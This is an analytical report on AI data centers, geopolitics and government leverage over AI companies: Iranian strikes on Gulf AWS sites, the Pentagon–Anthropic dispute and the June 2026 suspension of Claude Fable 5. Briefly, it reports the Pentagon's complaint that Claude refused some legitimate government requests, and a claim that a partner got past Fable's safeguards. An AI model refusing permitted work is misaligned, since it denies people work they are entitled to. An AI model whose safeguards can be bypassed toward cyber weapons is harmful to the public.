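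A second Amazon Web Services (AWS) availability zone in Bahrain failed in April, making the whole Bahrain region unavailable. In September AWS announced that it could not restore access there or in one of the UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Herald Business' *Nvidia, Amazon among US tech firms targeted*, which cites CNN, describes another missile strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain in late July. The July strike is less certain because the September report mentions only the disruptions of March and April.

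Iran has continued its threats. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said data centers and undersea cables were "not yet" on its target list but that many would be destroyed in a new war. This is hard to reconcile with the March target lists. On November 30 he told CNN that if President Trump resumed the war, Iran would strike data centers American companies were building in the region.

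### Military use of Amazon's cloud

The American military uses AWS, and Amazon has a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, software that helps American forces choose targets. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) cites reports from several news organizations that the military also used Anthropic's Claude models, which run on AWS, to identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran, despite a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

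None of this shows that any military used the three damaged sites. AWS can run a customer's work in data centers on several continents. It declined to comment on Iran's claims. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, found no public information that any of the armed forces in the war had used the sites. American rules also make use by the U.S. military less likely, because cloud contractors must keep Defense Department data in the United States or on the department's own premises unless an official authorizes another location.

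The known customers were not military. When AWS opened its UAE region in 2022, with a planned investment of more than $5 billion through 2036, it named a bank, a school operator and the country's health ministry among its users in the Middle East and North Africa. But a company would be unlikely to name an intelligence agency in a press release, and the sites could have helped a military. Data takes longer to travel greater distances, so a military that needed fast answers from an AI model might want to run it nearby. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off its access. A commercial data center in a third country can therefore support a war effort, but nobody has shown that the Gulf sites did.

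### The owners and sponsors of Stargate UAE

G42 is leading Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners, though news reports often describe the project as OpenAI's data center. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. He also chairs MGX, the Emirati investor in the American Stargate project.

The project's size is also easy to misstate because Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion, is only the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), everything after the first phase was still only planned in late October. The first 200 megawatts were due by the end of the year, but it was unclear how far construction had got.

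The campus needed Washington's consent as well as the UAE's because its chips require American export licenses. The two governments announced it during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report, says the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to the United States said the first batch of chips had arrived, and added, "We are not hedging."

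Stargate UAE is much closer to a state project than Amazon's data centers are. A security official's company leads the construction, and two governments negotiated the terms. Oracle's Larry Ellison has said the project will be able to serve every government agency in the UAE. The site is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked repeatedly during the war.

### When a data center becomes a lawful target

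The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian ones, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but states generally accept this definition as customary law, which binds them anyway.

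The definition does not mention owners. A private factory that makes artillery shells is a lawful target, while a health ministry's patient records office normally is not, even though it belongs to the state. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon would not be enough to make a data center a lawful target, because the test is whether the particular building serves military operations or is going to. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iran's stated reason for the March strikes is therefore legally weak. Iranian media said the IRGC had attacked "to identify the role" of the data centers in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before attacking.

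If an army had used a data center, the whole building could have become a military objective, even with banks and hospitals among its customers. Iran would still have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross would include damage to the civilian servers inside in that comparison, whereas the United States and Israel would not count civilian parts of a single building separately. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the data centers had no military use and were not almost certain to get one, but that too little is known for a final judgment.

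Stargate UAE had no working capacity when Iran threatened it, so only its intended future use could have legally justified an attack at that point. A general possibility of soldiers one day renting its chips would not have been enough. Rezaei's argument in November was economic, and Just Security's *Military Objective* notes that economic importance alone does not make civilian infrastructure a lawful target.

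### Why Iran chose data centers

RUSI's analysts think it "highly likely" that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, since a data center is a large target and Iran had been striking other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely. The Bahrain case is less clear because AWS said the strike there landed close to its facility. Iran may have aimed at the facility and missed, or damaged it while attacking something else.

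One explanation is that Iran believed the data centers supported American or Israeli operations. Both armed forces rely heavily on commercial clouds, which gave Iran some grounds for suspicion, and Lawfare reports that Iran accused the United States of using these sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. But RUSI considers it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether either military used them. The IRGC's talk of identifying the data centers' role fits that assessment. In principle, a strike could reveal military use if American operations visibly faltered afterward, but it would be a very crude test.

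Iran may instead have wanted to hurt the Gulf states. They have spent years presenting themselves as safe places to invest, and a strike on a data center damages that reputation as well as disrupting payments. Murphy, a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech, suggests in Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* that Iran may have been punishing the UAE for its ties with the United States. This doesn't fully explain why Iran chose Amazon. As RUSI points out, a strike on a data center used by Alibaba could also have frightened investors. Hitting an American company also let Iran threaten a sector that drives the US stock market.

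The third possibility, that Iran wanted a prominent target for retaliation, best explains the later threats. The IRGC threatened to strike one company facility for each assassination, and Zolfaghari threatened Israeli and American-owned infrastructure in return for attacks on Iranian power plants. Destroying an unfinished campus would have wrecked a $30 billion project that Trump had helped announce, without interrupting any military computing. By November Rezaei was talking openly about American economic targets and predicting a crisis worse than 1929. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that he gave no evidence that Iran could cause one, and most American data centers are far out of its reach.

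The explanations for the March strikes probably overlap. Iran seems to have suspected American technology companies in general of helping its enemies, without knowing much about the buildings it hit, and it could expect to cause economic damage even if the suspicion was wrong. RUSI says the strategic consequences largely don't depend on whether Iran's leaders or a junior commander ordered the attack. Who ordered it matters more for judging what Iran's government believed, because a local commander's choice of target on the second day of a war would be poor evidence of a settled national view.

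### From wartime targets to peacetime suspicion

The case offers little support for the idea that rivals see commercial data centers as part of a bid for dominance. Iran's complaints were about help with assassinations, intelligence work and attacks on Iranian territory in a war already under way. Unlike China, Iran was not competing with the United States to build the largest AI clusters. A country under bombardment also has strong reasons to call its targets military, whatever it privately thinks.

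But the case shows that a company's commercial motive may count for little once fighting starts. Amazon had paid for its data centers and rented them to banks and schools, while Stargate UAE had a national security adviser behind it and two governments' approval. Iran threatened both kinds of project but hit the more commercial one. The simplest explanation is that Amazon's sites were already running, so this isn't evidence that Iran preferred private targets. It does suggest that Amazon's status as a private business mattered little to Iran. Zolfaghari's category of companies with American shareholders would cover almost any large listed technology company.

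A peacetime rival has more time to investigate and much more to lose from a mistake. But it still cannot see whose work a data center is running, and cloud companies can quickly move that work to another country. It has to judge by the company's nationality and known contracts, as Iran apparently did.

In June 2025, before the war, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, criticized the plan to build some of the largest American data centers within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles, as Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025) reports. The White House replied that the president was fully committed to the Gulf deals.

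The UAE is reconsidering the design. Reuters' sources said in September that the country would probably spread the later phases across several sites, add air defenses, and perhaps put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Separating military from civilian work would give an enemy less reason to attack the civilian sites if it believed the separation was real, but it would not protect a data center that Iran chose because it was American and expensive.

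## Government stakes in AI companies and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that told a rival its own AI companies were private businesses would have to explain military contracts like Amazon's, the shares it holds or wants in such companies, and the orders it has given them. How much each tie matters depends on what it lets the state do.

### Buying from companies that can refuse

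By July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million would cover only about a day and a half of Alphabet's recent capital spending, so the contracts can't explain why anyone builds data centers. They let the Pentagon use the companies' models on terms that both sides accept.

Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on how the Pentagon could use the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to put them to "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Pentagon also objected to Claude's refusal of some government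 requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, and officials worried that it might fail them during an operation.

Negotiations collapsed in February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon formalized the label in early March, and its contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in military work. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). Anthropic said the Pentagon had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supplies, to make the company drop its restrictions. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified military systems.

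The armed forces kept using Claude after Trump's order, which gave them six months to switch. They reportedly used it in the strikes on Iran that began the day after the order.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one of the designations was unlawful. The law behind it defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin considered the designation "unlawful retaliation". She wrote that the government's actions came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

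The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how a technology works, so the Pentagon did not have to show bad intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. The ruling left other federal agencies free to use Claude, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

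An American diplomat could cite this dispute as proof that the companies are independent. Anthropic publicly turned down its own country's armed forces, kept refusing during a war, and won one of its two cases. A Chinese analyst could reply that the government punished the company for refusing, and that every other AI company saw this happen.

Both accounts are accurate. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic makes its own decisions. But because OpenAI was ready to supply the American military the same day, it is weak evidence that companies' objections could leave the military without advanced AI. A rival assessing American military power would care most about whether any leading company was willing to sell to the military.

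### Shares, votes and vetoes

Owning shares in a company can give a government influence over it that a customer lacks. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in Trump's second term, totaling around $30 billion, that involve stock or warrants (rights to buy stock later). Until 2026 the best-known deals involved chips, steel and minerals, but in June the news site NOTUS reported that officials had held preliminary talks with leading AI companies about government stakes.

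Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, describes a plan in which AI companies would voluntarily give the government shares, and the returns might pay for a dividend to American households. Sam Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. Trump said in June that his team would "look into" it.

SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* later reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% federal stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation at the time. Altman wanted every large American AI developer to put the same share into a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Creating such a fund would probably take an act of Congress. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in the autumn Trump was still saying only "I might" about taking stakes, and that in July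 a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about a stake.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, long funded by its founder's hedge fund, closed a deal in mid-2026 to raise about 50 billion yuan (over $7 billion) from outside investors, partly to pay for computing power. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* cites an account by The Information, a technology news site, that Reuters could not verify. According to that account, most investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng. They got no votes and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with voting rights and no lock-up.

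The state fund's stake in DeepSeek was tiny, about 0.28% on China's company register, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Another investor's filing implied that the whole company was worth about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). If the state fund paid the same price, its shares cost roughly 1 billion yuan, or $145 million.

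| Company | Government's holding | What it lets the government do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10% | No board seat, but it may buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | About 15% in effect | Largest shareholder, with a 10-year right to buy more |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share, without ordinary equity | Veto plant closures and some other major decisions |
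| OpenAI | 5%, proposed only | No terms announced |
| DeepSeek | About 0.28% after the first round | Reportedly vote and sell freely, unlike the other new investors |

The size of a holding is therefore a poor guide to the control it brings. Washington's golden share gives it more say over U.S. Steel's factories than a tenth of Intel's stock gives it over Intel's plans. At DeepSeek, 0.28% of the votes cannot decide anything, though the special terms suggest that Liang either could not or did not want to treat the state like other investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second, much larger round in October, so the state's combined share has probably grown.

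### Do Washington and Beijing want shares for the same reason?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees the American proposal for government stakes in AI companies mainly as a way to share AI's profits with the public (*China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, 2026). She thinks it would create a conflict of interest, because a government that owned part of an AI company might hesitate to act against it on safety or competition. Government ownership could also make the company "too big to fail".

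Zhang calls China's approach "platform state capitalism". In her view, the Chinese state manages its technology industry much as Alibaba manages an online marketplace, by attracting companies with subsidies, regulating how they deal with one another and making it hard for them to leave. Alibaba has invested in several AI laboratories partly by giving them credit for its own cloud, which ties them to its data centers. She thinks the state fund is doing something similar for the whole Chinese industry. If DeepSeek designs its widely used models to run well on Huawei's chips, more developers will want those chips, and China will depend less on Nvidia.

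The size of the DeepSeek stake, which became public after Zhang wrote, fits her argument fairly well, since a fund that wanted a large share of the profits would have bought more than 0.28%. But DeepSeek was already working closely with Huawei before the fund invested, so the state may not have needed shares to get that cooperation. Her contrast fits the OpenAI proposal better than the deals Washington has made. The Intel terms are meant to keep chip production in the United States, which is very close to Beijing's aim of self-sufficiency.

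The American plan may be the more awkward one for a government that wants to distance itself from its companies. A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the Treasury tens of billions of dollars that depended partly on OpenAI's data centers making money. Washington could still truthfully say that OpenAI's managers chose where and what to build, but it could no longer say that it had no financial interest in the outcome.

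### The backstop that the White House ruled out

In November 2025 an American official tried to put some distance between the government and AI companies' debts. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its computing power. She mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that the government would repay lenders if OpenAI couldn't. She soon wrote that the word had made her point unclear and that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop.

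The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman also said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

A guarantee would have mattered even if the government never paid anything. Suppose the guarantee let OpenAI borrow $10 billion at an interest rate two percentage points lower. That would save the company $200 million a year, and projects that private lenders had turned down might go ahead. Foreign governments could reasonably have counted the borrowed money as partly public.

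Sacks's statement was better evidence than a bare assurance to Beijing would have been, because he was addressing American lenders, who might charge AI companies more if they believed him. But it was still mostly talk, since no large AI company was about to fail and the government gave up nothing that day by refusing to rescue one.

Sacks also left room for other kinds of help. Less than two weeks later, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's electricity to match its data centers' consumption. By June 2026, Sacks had left his post and officials were discussing government shares in AI companies. Owning shares in a company would give the government a financial reason to rescue it. Sacks's successors had not repeated his promise not to bail out AI companies, and such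 a promise is hardest to keep when a company is about to collapse.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government went beyond buying and bargaining on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models. They were Claude Fable 5, released days earlier, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, including those on the company's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

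The order was almost certainly real. A US official confirmed it, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to the models, but did not tell the company to withdraw them from Americans.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that it now needs an export license for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly. A ban on access inside the United States depends on the idea of a "deemed export," under which showing controlled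 technology to a foreigner in California can legally count as sending it to that person's home country.

The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in specific countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not the model, and Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

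The two sides also disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Even the complaint that led to the government's order therefore came from a private company, one that is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

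The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

The order gave Washington no computing power, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But it showed that the government could get a leading company to turn off its best models within hours by sending a letter. American officials can no longer easily tell a rival that such models are beyond their control. OpenAI's case is even harder to explain to a rival, because the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after only a request from the White House, although it said such a process shouldn't become normal.

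### Powers to take computing capacity

Both states also have laws that might let them take over private computing capacity in an emergency. Lawmakers wrote these laws mostly with factories, vehicles and telephone lines in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to a data center.

| Law | What it lets the state do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States: Defense Production Act (1950) | Make a company accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other customers' | Congress has to keep renewing most of the powers |
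| United States: Military Selective Service Act | Take over a plant that refuses a military order | Covers "articles or materials", so perhaps not computing services |
| United States: Communications Act (1934) | Control communications facilities during a war or threat of war | Unclear whether a data center counts |
| China: National Defense Mobilization Law (2010) | Requisition equipment, facilities and sites from companies and individuals | Applies during mobilization; the state owes compensation |
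| China: National Intelligence Law (2017) | Demand help from any organization, and requisition buildings and communications equipment | Only for intelligence work; the state has to pay costs |

The Defense Production Act is probably the most useful American law for this purpose, because it covers services as well as goods. If the Pentagon placed a priority order with Google for the use of 10,000 chips, Google might have to make other customers wait. The company would still own and run the data center, and the government would pay. It is much less clear that the act could have forced Anthropic to remove Claude's restrictions, since that would mean changing the product as well as delivering it sooner. President Biden's 2023 executive order used another part of the act to make companies report their largest computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

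China's mobilization law applies more easily to data centers. It lets the state requisition civilian facilities, equipment, sites and other goods used for production, services or daily life, which would cover almost any server hall. The national legislature's standing committee normally decides on mobilization, but the government and the military leadership can take emergency measures before it decides, reporting to it as they do so. China's intelligence law imposes a duty to assist even without a mobilization. American surveillance law has a partial counterpart, which can compel communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages, but that duty concerns data and does not entitle an agency to use a company's chips for its own work.

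The bigger difference is how a company can challenge an order it thinks is unlawful. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one court, while a Chinese company would have to bring its case before judges who answer to the Communist Party. American courts have also stopped a wartime seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so, but it left Congress free to give a later president that power.

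## What governments have done to slow or limit construction

A government would probably need an emergency to take over a private data center, but it can stop one before work begins by refusing an ordinary permit. In 2026, American states, counties and towns halted or delayed projects, and Beijing had already told local officials to stop backing wasteful ones. None of these governments seems to have acted to reassure a foreign rival. A rival may still benefit, because an unbuilt data center poses no threat, but the rival has no say in how long the limits last.

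### Who can stop a data center

In the United States, state and local governments hold most of the powers to slow or limit construction. China's central government has more direct control, though local officials carry out much of it.

| Lever | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Mostly states, counties and cities | Local governments, with energy reviews by higher-level planners |
| Grid connections | Utilities and regional grid operators, under state and federal regulators | State-owned grid companies, under central regulators |
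| Land | Local zoning; Washington controls only federal land | Local governments, which sell rights to use state-owned land |
| Chips | Washington, mainly through export licenses | Central regulators, who have told companies to stop buying some foreign chips |
| Credit | Mostly private lenders | State banks, and central limits on local government borrowing |
| Direct orders | Governors, to state agencies; Washington needs a law that covers the case | Party and government bodies at every level |

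Washington has little power to slow or limit construction, as electricity regulation shows. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states, told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for very large customers. It left siting, retail service and rates to the states, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The six did not include the operator of the main Texas grid, which is mostly outside the commission's authority because it has few connections to other states.

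An American president who promised a rival country to halt construction would need an act of Congress or the cooperation of dozens of states to keep that promise. The federal government has more control over chips, but in peacetime it mostly uses that control to decide which foreigners can buy them.

### The pause in Texas

Texas has the country's fastest-growing data center market. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid, to stop approving data center connections until they had audited every project in the queue. Large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026).

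Many of those projects will probably never be built, because a developer can request power in several places before choosing one. Utilities and power producers, including Oncor and Vistra, backed the audit as a way to weed out speculative requests, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*.

The directive covered data centers of every type and size in the queue, but Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that it did not affect those already operating. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two other likely exemptions: projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and projects that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. Several gas and power companies expected the uncertainty to increase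 demand for on-site generation, so some developers could respond to the pause by buying gas turbines instead of building fewer data centers.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, postponed its first joint study of how much power the waiting projects could have. It said it would approve no large data centers until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 49.8 gigawatts at risk of delay, about 20% of the planned American total, Utility Dive reports.

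That forecast was made two days into the pause, and no one has a reliable count of the projects the pause delayed. The four biggest American spenders barely changed their spending plans between July and October. But those plans cover the whole world, and a project still waiting for a grid connection in August would have spent much of its money in later years. The pause probably had little effect on construction in 2026, and its later effect depends on how long it lasts.

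### A second freeze, and its end

On September 21 Abbott also ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data center projects. The commission handles permits for air pollution and construction-site stormwater. Two advocacy groups still counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The commission then suspended 17 construction approvals and shut down the automated system that had let projects through.

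Abbott lost his reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the freeze right after the vote. On Friday, November 13, his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities. By Monday the commission was issuing permits again. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that one of the first went to a gas plant of about 750 megawatts for SpaceX's planned $24 billion data center project.

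Some reports of the reversal confuse the two freezes. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* suggests that the whole pause had ended, but the state had resumed only environmental permits. ERCOT had responses from 433 of 465 projects by November 5, enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis", according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT planned to publish its findings on December 10. At the end of November, there was no sign that it had resumed approving grid connections.

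Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She can replace Abbott's directives immediately. New laws would take longer, since bills passed in the spring generally take effect in September. Developers are reportedly hurrying to get permits before she takes office.

A foreign analyst could have read about each of Abbott's orders within a day. But the orders were a poor guide to what state agencies were doing, and the environmental freeze was undone over one weekend.

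The audit could be more useful to such an analyst than the pause. It covers each developer's financing, including government money and tax incentives, and who holds a controlling interest. This information would help show who decides on a project and who pays for it, if ERCOT publishes more than statewide totals.

### Voters, water and electricity bills

Abbott's stated reasons were entirely local. His letter mentioned affordable electricity, a reliable grid and water for Texas communities, and also praised the state's "national leadership in technological innovation and investment". He was seeking reelection at the time, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026). The Texas Tribune reported that Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, wanted a law instead and called the directive "all hat and no cattle".

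Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reported in May that legislators in at least 14 states were considering moratoriums. In July, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause, which Tom's Hardware says applies to projects above 50 megawatts. Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia after public protests. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results favored restrictions or opposed development, according to a tally that Mesa cites.

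Limits like these can be harder to undo than a promise to a foreign government. Voters who object to noise and higher bills will keep objecting whether or not China builds less, and overturning a ballot measure usually takes another vote or a court case. But the limits don't cap construction nationally, because a company that one county turns away can try the next county, another state or the Gulf.

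Developers may also be able to satisfy objectors without building less. Hinojosa wants them to use union labor, prove that households won't pay more for power or water, and do without subsidies. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN. If developers met her conditions, Texas could end up with nearly as much computing power as it would have without them, but the companies would pay more for it.

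### Beijing's campaign against wasteful projects

In China, the central government has tried to restrain local officials who wanted to build data centers. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Reuters reported that month that the NDRC, China's top economic planning agency, had reviewed the industry and tightened the rules for data centers planned after March 20, 2025. The rules required new projects to have an agreement to buy electricity and to meet a minimum level of use, and they barred local governments from taking part in small projects.

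Reuters also found that more than 100 projects had fallen through in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The new rules had been in force for only about four of those months, so they can't explain most of the cancellations. Many local governments had probably concluded on their own that the data centers would lose money.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese regulators had also told state-funded data centers less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Some projects stopped before construction began. In this case, Beijing accepted slower construction to become less dependent on American suppliers.

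China's total computing capacity kept growing very fast despite both policies. Cancelling a half-empty server hall frees money and electricity for a better one, and the national computing network is meant to put the remaining chips to fuller use. An American official would be right to see these policies as an effort to compete more efficiently.

The campaign is also harder to follow from abroad than the Texas pause. Beijing publishes its broad plans, but detailed instructions may reach local officials as internal notices, and outsiders often learn of them from unnamed sources. Satellite images could show that work at a building site had stopped, but not why. The planners could also relax the rules without announcing it, and no legislature or independent court would slow them down.

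### Federal policy without brakes

The Trump administration has made construction easier by speeding up permits and opening federal land. In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

A few days later he and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The headline of the Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), indicates that the accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the reported terms limits data centers. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four biggest spenders, did not sign.

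A rival could see that the companies had signed, but would need the auditors' findings to know whether they had complied. The accord is not legally binding, so a company could abandon it at any time.

American officials could truthfully tell Beijing that they lack a simple legal way to stop construction, but that would be a weak excuse because they haven't asked Congress for one. Trump also criticized New York's pause, which required nothing from Washington. In Texas, by contrast, regulators were already asking the legislature for more authority over large computing customers, according to Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit*. Once his own voters objected, Abbott was willing to stop approvals and found a way to do it under the regulators' existing powers.

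### Does invoking the rival prevent restraint?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that Washington is reluctant to regulate AI because officials and companies describe it as a race the country must win, so any rule that slows developers looks like help for the enemy. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters assume that each month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by removing risks.

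The policy makes sense only if a brief burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation causes delays that matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty development takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions fail. Against the first, he cites a popular public ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China at the time.

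If such a large advantage in computing power produces such a small lead, slowing construction should sacrifice little. But the figures are old for a fast-moving field, and they compare how well chatbots please their users. They don't measure how many AI systems a country could run at once in a crisis, and extra data centers would help most with that.

There is plenty of evidence that people cite competition with China when they argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google cited national security when it asked Washington to override state laws on the most advanced models. It is harder to show that speakers use China as a pretext, because they may believe what they say. Abiri's most suggestive example is from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing on privacy included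 a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook had an obvious reason to say so, and the hearing had little to do with a race for AI.

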